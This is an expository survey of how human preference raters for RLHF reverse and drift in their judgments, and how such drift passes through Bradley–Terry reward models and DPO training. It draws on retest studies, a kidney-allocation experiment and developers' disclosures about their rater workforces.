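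People can pick up a group's norm even when the norm reflects nothing real. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, studied judgments of autokinesis, the illusion that a stationary point of light in a dark room moves. Planted participants taught groups one of two arbitrary norms, and the researchers then replaced the members over several "generations". The more arbitrary the norm, the less people conformed to it. If preference raters behave similarly, a reviewer's bizarre tastes may not spread far, but a mild, plausible bias could, and would be harder to notice.

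A developer that wants all its chatbot's answers to be short can calibrate raters to that standard if the guidelines state it. Reviewers can also correct a rater who misread the prompt, missed a false claim or clicked without reading. But when a careful rater prefers a different answer than the reviewer does, the manager should leave the label unchanged.

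## How often do people reverse their own preference judgments when asked again?

When two chatbot answers are both acceptable and the guidelines favor neither, managers have no reference answer to check a rater's choice against. They can compare her choice with her colleagues' choices, but her colleagues may have different preferences. The remaining check is to ask her again. If she doesn't repeat her choice, her first label was weaker evidence of her preferences than it seemed.

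In three studies that asked people to repeat judgments after a few days or weeks, people gave a different answer about a quarter to a third of the time. As with hidden repeats, the reversal rate alone can't show drift. The kettle rater, with a constant 60 percent chance of picking the long answer, had a reversal rate of 48 percent. If her chance fell to 30 percent between the two occasions, the rate would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent, only slightly higher.

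The direction of the changes is much more informative. Without drift, she switches from long to short 24 percent of the time and from short to long equally often. With drift, she switches from long to short 42 percent of the time and from short to long 12 percent of the time.

When the items have no common feature, such as length, that would show the direction of the changes, an analyst can check whether reversals become more frequent as the time between judgments grows. If a rater's standard keeps changing, reversals should be more common after a month than after a day, whereas random inconsistency should produce them equally often at both intervals.

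### Labels for offensive language

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports that crowdworkers who labeled hate speech a second time repeated their own label 74.5 percent of the time on average.

In the later study *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Retest agreement was 74.4 percent for offensive language and 74.2 percent overall. Individual rates ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few careless people can't explain the result. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones.

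Two of the tasks were social (offensive language and sentiment), and two were linguistic, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People weren't clearly more consistent on the linguistic tasks. They repeated 72.6 percent of their answers about whether a sentence followed, slightly less than for offensive language. So people also reverse themselves on questions that are supposed to have a correct answer, and a reversal isn't good evidence that the question was a matter of taste.

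Abercrombie and colleagues also describe two older studies of how the time between ratings affects consistency. Li and colleagues (2010) had people repeat a task of matching words between translations after a week, two weeks or a month, and consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found more inconsistency as the gap grew from minutes to days. People's fading memory of their first answers could explain much of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result, but it is a less natural explanation for Li and colleagues' result, because their shortest gap was a week.

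### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger retest. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including dependents, years on the waiting list, past crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could do up to five sessions with up to three days between them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers the 404 who finished at least three sessions.

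Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) lists all six. In one, patient A has no dependents, is obese, doesn't drink and has committed no serious crimes. Patient B has three dependents, is a normal weight, has one alcoholic drink a day and has committed two serious crimes. The other four features are the same.

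Keswani and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly, so someone who chose patient A in eight showings out of ten has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favored the same patient.

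These percentages aren't comparable with the retest results for offensive language, although they look better. A retest compares two answers, and ten showings make 45 possible pairs. The person who chose A eight times gave different answers in 8 × 2 = 16 of those pairs, so her 20 percent would be 36 percent by the usual retest measure.

The measure also stays well below 50 percent even when choices are random. Someone who flipped a coin every time would, by chance, choose one patient more often than the other. She would depart from her more frequent choice only about 38 percent of the time over ten showings, and about 34 percent over six. An average of 20 percent is therefore more than half the rate expected from random choice.

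People changed their answers more often on comparisons that were close by their own standards, as estimated from their other answers. They also did so more often if they used more features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is therefore more than random noise. The higher rate on close comparisons doesn't support this, because random error would also cause the most reversals where a person is nearly indifferent.

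### Did their way of deciding change?

The researchers looked for change in how people decided by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Each model estimates how much weight the person gave each feature. To compare any two sessions, the researchers used both models to predict the answers to 10,000 random comparisons and measured how well the predictions agreed, correcting for chance as kappa does.

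Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew, which is what drift would produce. A model based on 60 answers is imprecise, but that imprecision should affect short and long intervals alike, so it can't explain the fall.

Still, the trend is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Longer gaps are also more likely to involve session 1. It is in one of the four pairs of neighboring sessions, and in the only pair four sessions apart, sessions 1 and 5. If people were still learning the task in session 1 and didn't change after that, agreement would also fall as the gap grew.

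Keswani and colleagues next split people at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. Most people were either stable on both (147) or unstable on both (153), and the other 104 were stable on only one.

The people who gave the most stable answers to repeated comparisons showed the clearest trend, relying on fewer features over the sessions. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 for someone who considers a single feature and about 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) for someone who weights all eight equally. Among people with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session, with a correlation of −0.23 for those whose models were also stable and −0.19 for the rest.

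The repeated comparisons can easily miss a change in how someone weighs the criteria. Suppose someone cares a lot about dependents and a little about drinking. She chooses patient B, who has three dependents and one drink a day. If she stops caring about drinking, her weights have changed, but she still chooses patient B.

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the simplification. People may have got tired and fallen back on the one or two features they cared about most, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and keep the second, but the choices alone don't show which kind occurred. A third possibility is that people answered less erratically. Random answers make irrelevant features seem to matter somewhat, so a person who answers more consistently can seem to use fewer features.

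The people who were unstable on both measures kept using many features. Their feature weights seem to shift a great deal, but the correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift is weak evidence of this. The total sums the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall, and random error in the estimates would also make it grow.

### Unsteady people are harder to predict

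The researchers also trained AI models to predict the choices. The models had higher error rates for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained on each person's own answers, and 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everyone's answers together.

Much of this difference would exist even without drift. If someone departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20 percent of the time.

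Error that grows with the time since training is better evidence of change. In the least stable group, error grew significantly when the network was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the growth was just short of significance for session 2 (p = 0.06). But after training on session 4, the only later answers come from session 5, so the rising error could mean that people got tired during that session. The results for session 1 are more convincing because the later answers span several sessions.

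The kidney study provides good evidence of inconsistency and some evidence of drift within two weeks. The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and they had little reason to settle on a rule for deciding. A rater who judges chatbot answers full time has more practice and written guidelines, so her rates of inconsistency and drift could be quite different.

### Comparing AI responses three days apart

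*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested people on comparisons much closer to those in RLHF. Participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Only one response in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

Ten people came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68 percent.

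| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Implied error per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column applies the retest formula, 1 − 2e(1 − e), from the discussion of hidden repeats. Here e is the chance that a person departs from her usual preference on one occasion, not the chance of a wrong answer, since there are no right answers.

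The 20 percent figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes two possible answers and these people had a third, "about the same." All 75 comparisons had a clear preference the first time, so a tie the second time counts as a change. In the main dataset, 18 percent of the judgments were ties. If the repeats had ties at that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be ties, and only about 14 percent of the 75 choices would have reversed.

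Raters may also have repeated their first choices because they remembered them. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 77 percent, and the range should be wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. Strong preferences are probably more stable than slight ones, but a gap this large between the two groups would appear by chance about one time in six even if both were equally stable.

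Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. It predicted 72.8 percent of them, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9 percent. This comparison overstates how close the model is to its limit, because both answers in a retest contain random error, while a model's prediction is compared with only one answer. If people depart from their usual preference 15 percent of the time, a model that always predicted the usual preference would be right 85 percent of the time.

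The retest can't show whether these people's judgments drifted, because it counts changes towards and away from the personalized response the same way and covers only one interval.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets: PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

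Both figures include many differences that aren't inconsistencies. The PRISM search matched only prompts, and the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In nearly all the others, a rater had given different scores to different responses to the same prompt, as raters should if one response is better.

The PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider the prompts in four of these to differ in harmfulness. In one of the four, for instance, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps. By the definitions in the study's appendix, the rater in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

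The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of those cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Twenty-two percent of raters scored two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app more than 30 points apart. The average scores were still nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3) because the differences went in both directions and mostly canceled. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group reacted to the wording.

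### Is there a preference to measure?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers don't express a preference. They draw on survey research, in particular a 1964 study by Philip Converse, which found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many of the answers seemed to be "non-attitudes", given by people who had no opinion.

Researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored exactly the same prompt and response, from the same model, more than once. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including one in which a person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that in another 14, people had constructed a preference on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to errors such as not reading the response,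 and one to a real but unsettled view.

The 44 cases can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose only cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart. People who gave "Hello" the same score every time aren't included. The researchers also relied heavily on content to categorize the cases. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. That may be right, but careless clicking would have produced the same scores.

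Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. The first point is weak, since attention checks are usually easy, and half of the 18 declining workers in the photograph study met the standard for theirs. Inattention could also vary with content, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about politics. The effect of wording is harder to attribute to inattention, since carelessness alone wouldn't lead a whole group to find one version of the reactor request more harmful.

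A reward model can account for inconsistent raters by estimating a separate error rate for each rater and a difficulty for each item, but the cause of the inconsistency still matters because different causes need different treatments. A developer might discard answers from people who have no preference (non-attitudes), but reword the question where people construct their preferences as they answer. Inconsistency is also related to the scores raters give. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest.

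However, that comparison measures how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they vary overall, and it doesn't use repeated items. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 95 counts as more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild cases from severe ones. Strict raters may therefore look consistent because their scores cluster at the top of the scale. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, but it also changed for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half.

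For pairwise comparisons, the two sides disagree less than it seems. A rater who has no preference and clicks at random picks each response half the time. Under a noise model, this would mean she finds the two equally good, which is a reasonable way to treat her answers. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly say that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts can be treated as having a weak preference for A.

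The disagreement matters most when an irrelevant factor determines the answer. A rater with no preference who always clicks the response on the left will make the same choice in a plain retest, but will reverse it if the retest swaps the two responses, as the kidney study did with its patients. Rewording the prompt similarly tests whether wording affects the answer.

Repeating items to check raters' consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a $5,000 project, 5 percent would cost $250. Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual, because an estimate of 75 percent agreement would typically be off by about 10 points. But 100 raters with 20 repeats each would give 2,000 repeats, which is enough to estimate the group's agreement to within a point or two. The manager could also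 use the same 2,000 judgments to test for drift by showing half of the repeats after a day and half after several weeks, and counting the changes in each direction.

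## Which kinds of drift survive in pairwise comparisons and reach a reward model?

A rater's judgments can drift without affecting the reward model trained on her choices. A comparison records only which of two responses she preferred, so a change that lowers her opinion of both equally doesn't alter the recorded choice. Other changes do reach the reward model, and its training formula shows which ones.

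### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In Lambert's description, each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the two items' combined strength. If response A has strength 3 and response B has strength 1, a judge picks A three times out of four.

If we write each strength as eʳ, where r is the response's reward, the formula becomes:

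P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

The model's probability that a rater chooses A over B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. A difference of 0 gives A a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives it 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of response quality.

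### Adding the rater to the formula

To include drift, we can replace the reward of each response with the score that a particular rater would give it at time t:

score of A = wₜ·x(A) − sₜ

Here x(A) lists the qualities of response A, such as its accuracy and length, wₜ lists the rater's criterion weights, and sₜ is her severity. The dot means multiplying each quality by its weight and adding up the results. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes raters in much the same way, with personal weights and a personal threshold.

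Two more terms cover the rest of her behavior. Her sharpness, aₜ, is how reliably the response with the higher score wins. Her position habit, hₜ, is her tendency to choose the response on the left, and p is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The log-odds that she prefers A are then:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = aₜ{[wₜ·x(A) − sₜ] − [wₜ·x(B) − sₜ]} + hₜp

= aₜwₜ·[x(A) − x(B)] + hₜp

A change in a rater's severity doesn't affect her pairwise choices if it applies equally to both responses. For example, a rater who starts scoring every response two points lower will make the same choices as before. This follows from algebra rather than measurement. If she becomes stricter only about refusals, only refusals lose points, and the change acts like a new criterion weight.

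Position habits mostly average out if the developer randomizes which response goes on the left. Suppose response A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, sharpness is 1 and hₜ is 0.5. The rater picks A 73 percent of the time when it is on the left and 50 percent when it is on the right. The average is 61.6 percent, close to the 62.2 percent expected with no habit. But if the newer model's response always appeared on the left, the reward model would learn to favor the newer model's style.

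### Where severity comes back

Severity matters again when raters judge responses one at a time. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a safety reward model trained with an extra term for telling safe responses from unsafe ones. Adding the term raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73.0 to 90.4 percent. A rater who becomes stricter about what counts as unsafe would change the labels such a term depends on.

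A change in a rater's severity can also affect comparisons if she has a "both bad" option. Suppose two responses deserve a 3 and a 4. A rater who accepts anything above 2.5 will choose the better one. If her threshold rises to 5, she will mark both as bad, and the pair may never reach the reward model. Her severity then affects which pairs the model learns from, even though it doesn't change which response she prefers.

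Ties and strength ratings involve a different bar, which is how large a difference must be before she reports it. Developers who discard the strength of preference avoid most of this problem, but Meta's researchers used it in the training loss:

loss = −ln σ[r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m]

The symbol σ is the logistic function, and m is a margin that depends on the rating. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the training step that widens the gap is about 46 percent larger for a rating of "significantly better" than for "better". So if a rater starts giving the top rating less often, the reward model will learn smaller differences between responses, even if her choices stay the same.

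Adding a margin based on raters' strength ratings raised the reward model's average accuracy only from 62.5 percent to about 63 percent. A developer who suspects that raters' use of the strength scale is drifting would therefore lose little accuracy by leaving the margin out.

### Changed weights and lost sharpness

Changes in criterion weights do the most damage. Suppose response A is one unit more accurate than response B, and B is one unit longer. Early in the project, raters give accuracy a weight of 1.0 and length a weight of 0.5. Later they swap the two weights. Sharpness is 1, and the raters have no position habit.

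| Labels | Difference in score, A − B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Early weights | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Late weights | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Early and late labels in equal numbers | 0 (as learned by the reward model) | 50% |
| Early weights with half the sharpness | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 56% |

When the developer pools the early and late labels, A and B win equally often, so the reward model learns to score them equally, even though the raters preferred one early on and the other later.

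If raters become half as sharp, they still favor A, but less strongly. The developer can compensate by collecting about four times as many labels, as with essay raters who get worse at telling good work from bad.

A pair in which one response is better on both qualities helps to distinguish a change in weights from a change in sharpness. If A is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, its lead is 1.5 with either set of weights, so raters choose it 82 percent of the time both early and late. If sharpness halves, they choose it only 68 percent of the time. A change in raters' choices on trade-offs but not on clear winners therefore suggests that the weights have changed.

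### What the reward model learns from a mixture

In practice, a shift may affect only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose chance of choosing a response has moved by δ, the pooled chance moves by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, a response that used to win half its comparisons will win 53 percent, and its learned reward will rise by about 0.12 relative to the other response.

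Such a small advantage can grow when the developer trains a chatbot on the reward. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, a reward shift of Δr multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. With a λ of 0.1, a shift of 0.12 would more than triple the odds. Real training may stop well short of that optimum. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also chose their values for f and δ as illustrations, and nobody has measured either in raters of AI responses.

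Pooling labels from different periods can also reverse the raters' average preference. Suppose raters favored A by 4 points when they gave a third of the labels, and B by 1.5 points when they gave the rest. On average they favored A by 0.33 points, but A wins only 45 percent of the comparisons because each comparison counts as one vote, however strong the preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when choices depend on information the reward model doesn't have, training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a rule known as the Borda count. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also notes that training on people with different preferences doesn't necessarily rank responses by their average value to those people. Both papers apply to drift because a rater whose judgments change affects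 the pooled data just as two raters who disagree would.

### Do comparisons work better in practice?

If comparisons remove differences in severity, raters should agree more when they compare items than when they score them, and several experiments have found this. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowdworkers judging students' short answers were right 73 percent of the time when they sorted the answers into categories and 86 percent when they compared them. Agreement between workers rose from 0.66 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures, and reliability was 0.62 with a rating scale and 0.77 with comparisons.

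*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons than for ratings. In the second study, five experts judged paintings, and the advantage tended to be largest for qualities that the rubric defined least clearly.

The largest gap between pairwise comparisons and rubric scoring comes from *JudgmentBench* (2026), which gave annotators work of known relative quality. The correlation between the annotators' ranking and the intended one was 0.908 with comparisons and 0.150 with a detailed rubric. Annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric. However, about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons from the rubric were ties, so the rubric may have been too coarse to separate the items.

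All of these measurements compare different people or methods, not the same person over time. They are consistent with the prediction that a rater's strictness matters less in comparisons, but they don't show that her comparisons stay steady for months.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. Comparisons beat a majority vote of three raters by a wider margin when the raters' thresholds differed more. The researchers also gave the simulated raters a shared bias against an irrelevant feature, such as the race of the person in a profile picture. Comparisons showed less of this bias than majority votes but didn't remove it. The formula predicts that the bias will survive because it is a criterion weight.

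### Training on labels that change over time

Researchers have tested how changing preferences affect training, but with simulated changes. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) gave the Bradley–Terry model a reward that depends on time. Their version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives older comparisons less weight. At their usual setting, a comparison made 14 time steps before the newest one counts about half as much.

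One experiment used 10,000 pairs of responses spread over 100 time steps. One existing reward model labeled the early pairs and another labeled the late ones. A version of Llama 2 was then trained on these pairs and tested for agreement with the later reward model. Standard DPO did as much as 20 percentage points worse than time-weighted DPO when the two reward models disagreed on nearly all the pairs and the switch between them came late.

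When the reward models disagreed on 70 percent or fewer of the pairs, however, the two methods did about equally well. In another experiment, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to safety, time weighting helped at 70 percent too. Neither experiment tested disagreement below 50 percent. Drift in real raters is probably much smaller, since people in the retest studies changed only a quarter to a third of their answers, and many of those changes were random.

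Giving new labels more weight also assumes that the new standard is the right one. That assumption makes sense if raters have learned the guidelines better or if users' tastes have changed. But if the raters in the worked example should have kept putting accuracy first, time weighting would make the reward model favor the longer response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related approach at Meta, where each round of training used all the available comparisons for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO.

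Mou and colleagues used drift from real people, but in classifying photographs rather than comparing pairs. Their system learned when to classify a photograph itself and when to pass it to a human whose accuracy changed over time as a real crowdworker's had. For three workers whose accuracy had changed a lot, a system that took time into account was right 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 percent for one that did not.

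The researchers then replayed the workers' actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The system did nearly as well without feedback on a worker's recent answers, so most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of her session. This suggests that it can be useful to know when a label was made. But photographs have right answers, and the system was trained and tested on the same worker's curve, so the gains may not carry over to preferences or to new raters.

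Other simulations use invented error rates. *Training with Streaming Annotation* (2020) assigned an error level to each month of labeling. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated tired and moody annotators but had to assume their average performance, because its researchers found no studies of it.

### When experienced raters judge newer models

So far, we have assumed that early and late raters judge the same kinds of responses. But in a long project, raters judge the first model's responses when they are new and a later model's once they are experienced.

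Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over that time, raters chose "negligibly better" or "unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often. The researchers attribute this to better models, since it is hard to choose between two good responses. That is plausible, but raters were also becoming more familiar with the task, new raters were joining, prompts were getting harder, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or parts of words). Raters who had grown reluctant to use the strongest rating would have produced the same trend.

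This overlap can make drift worse for the reward model. In the worked example, early and late labels covered the same kind of pair, so pooling them canceled the preference. But a reward model is itself a language model, so it can probably recognize an older chatbot's style. If early raters judged only old responses and late raters only new ones, it could learn to weight accuracy more in old-style responses and length more in new-style ones. It would then apply the late raters' weights in full to new responses, which are the ones it has to score.

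The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on held-out comparisons, wouldn't reveal this mistake. Meta's researchers, for example, held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. Held-out pairs come from the same raters and models as the training pairs, so a reward model that makes this mistake will still predict them well.

Statistical controls can't fix the problem after the fact. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences still drift after controlling for the prompt's topic, the model version and changes in the guidelines. But if every rater's experience rises in step with the model version, controlling for model version will also absorb the drift.

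### Giving old and new pairs to both groups

A developer can separate the two explanations by having both new and experienced raters judge both old and new pairs in the same week, under the same guidelines. The developer should assign pairs at random within each group and use only old pairs that the experienced raters haven't seen.

Suppose each pair contains a more accurate response and a longer one. The table shows how often raters would choose the more accurate response under three explanations.

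| Raters | Pairs | Only the raters changed | Only the responses changed | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Old | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Experienced | Old | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| New | New | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Experienced | New | 38% | 38% | 38% |

An ordinary project collects only the first and last rows, which are identical under all three explanations. Distinguishing the explanations requires the middle rows. If the two effects aren't additive in log-odds, experience may have changed how raters judge new responses in particular, perhaps because they have learned to spot a flaw that the older model didn't have.

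This design is a logical solution, but none of these studies tested it on raters of AI responses. It also does not solve the problem of attrition, which the developer can check for by mixing in hidden repeats of pairs that the experienced raters judged in their first weeks.

Smaller drifts take more comparisons to detect. With 100 independent comparisons in each row, a change from 62 to 38 percent would almost always be visible. The developer would need about 4,400 in each row for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 53 percent, and more if each rater supplied many of the comparisons.

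Once the data include all four combinations, the developer could give the reward model each rater's tenure as an extra input during training, then fix it at one value when scoring responses. Adding tenure only to the prompt might not work, since adding the time step to the prompt made little difference in Son and colleagues' DPO experiments. The developer would also have to decide whether to keep the newcomers' standard or the veterans'.

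## Do tenure effects in RLHF labeling differ from those in classic annotation?

There appears to be no published curve showing how people's judgments of AI responses change over weeks or months of rating them. To predict how a rater will judge in her tenth week, a manager has to rely on studies of people grading exams or labeling tweets and photographs, and there are good arguments for and against doing so.

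The argument for relying on the older findings is that the same kind of people are doing the same kind of work. A rater reads an item, compares it with a mental standard and records a judgment, hundreds of times. Learning, boredom and the influence of the previous item come from how people read and decide. Researchers have seen these effects in judgments of essays, lessons, translations and circles, so they probably occur with chatbot answers too. Vendors also train and check preference raters much as exam boards train and check markers. When people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days, they were about as inconsistent as people who relabeled offensive language.

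The argument against applying older findings to RLHF labeling is that the older studies disagree so much. Crowdworkers stayed accurate for months, while three students labeling tweets came to agree much less. Essay raters converged over a few scoring periods, but classroom observers diverged over two years. If results depend this much on conditions, a finding applies only to work done under similar conditions, and comparing AI responses combines several unusual ones. The most unusual is that raters can change the items they later rate. A developer may train a new model on their choices and send its responses back to them, whereas an examiner's marks don't alter next week's essays.

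The first view is more convincing about which changes can happen, and the second is more convincing about how large they will be. But some of the proposed differences between RLHF labeling and classic annotation are much better supported than others.

### How developers have selected and trained raters

Developers' early papers describe quite different workforces. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarization model on people's comparisons of summaries. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that the researchers on that project agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. When annotators discussed the comparisons, agreement reached 95 percent.

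OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened them partly on how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive content matched the researchers' own, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents. OpenAI also revised its guidelines during the project.

Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the same year. Chalkidis reports that Bai and colleagues hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, kept the most prolific ones and didn't filter them by agreement. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Gooding and colleagues add that average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers was poor. So only some preference projects coach raters to agree with researchers, and that coaching can't explain a general difference between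 RLHF and classic annotation.

The closest thing to a published curve of tenure effects is the trend in preference-strength ratings across weekly batches in Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2. However, it pools all the raters and can't separate the effect of their experience from that of the changing models.

Developers have disclosed less since then. Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in OpenAI's papers on GPT-4 and later models, and nothing about training or screening in Google's report on the first Gemini. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 in 2024 and Claude 4 in 2025 say that data work platforms engage and manage the workers, and its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says much the same. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how long a typical rater stays, or whether anyone compares a rater's later judgments with earlier ones.

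*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports that applicants for annotation work had to rate responses, correct flawed ones and write better ones. Those who passed then had to complete a calibration phase, and quality control continued while they worked.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Raters had to complete ten training tasks first, and the organizers removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. But the organizers also told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

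In the evaluation study *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors with relevant degrees supplied 933 reviews, or about 20 each, which left little time for their judgments to drift. A separate team recruited the contractors and handled all contact with them, which kept the researchers from influencing their answers. That team could exclude people for low agreement with other annotators, and excluded one person.

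### What selection for agreement does to a tenure curve

When a developer hires the raters who agree most with researchers on a screening test, their agreement can appear to decline afterward. Suppose every applicant would match the researchers on 75 percent of items in the long run, and each takes a 40-item test. The top fifth will average about 85 percent by luck. If the developer hires them, their measured agreement will drop by about ten points when they start work, even though their judgment hasn't changed. Real applicants differ in ability, so the drop would be smaller, but a manager should still leave the screening test out of any curve of agreement over time.

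Raters who share a vendor and a trainer may also judge alike, which makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a formula from survey research, for the case where each rater gives one label:

effective number of raters = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here N raters work in clusters of n, and ρ is the correlation between raters' judgments within a cluster. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula accounts only for precision, not for drift that all the raters share.

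It is not known whether coaching makes preference raters drift less. Research on exam marking suggests that contact with a shared standard helps, but observers who were told only how well they agreed with their partners became less accurate together.

### No agreed answer

*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often have no true label to check against. In the summary project, even researchers who knew the task well disagreed on many comparisons, which directly supports this point. Raters may also drift more because reviewers have no agreed answer to correct them with, but that is only an inference.

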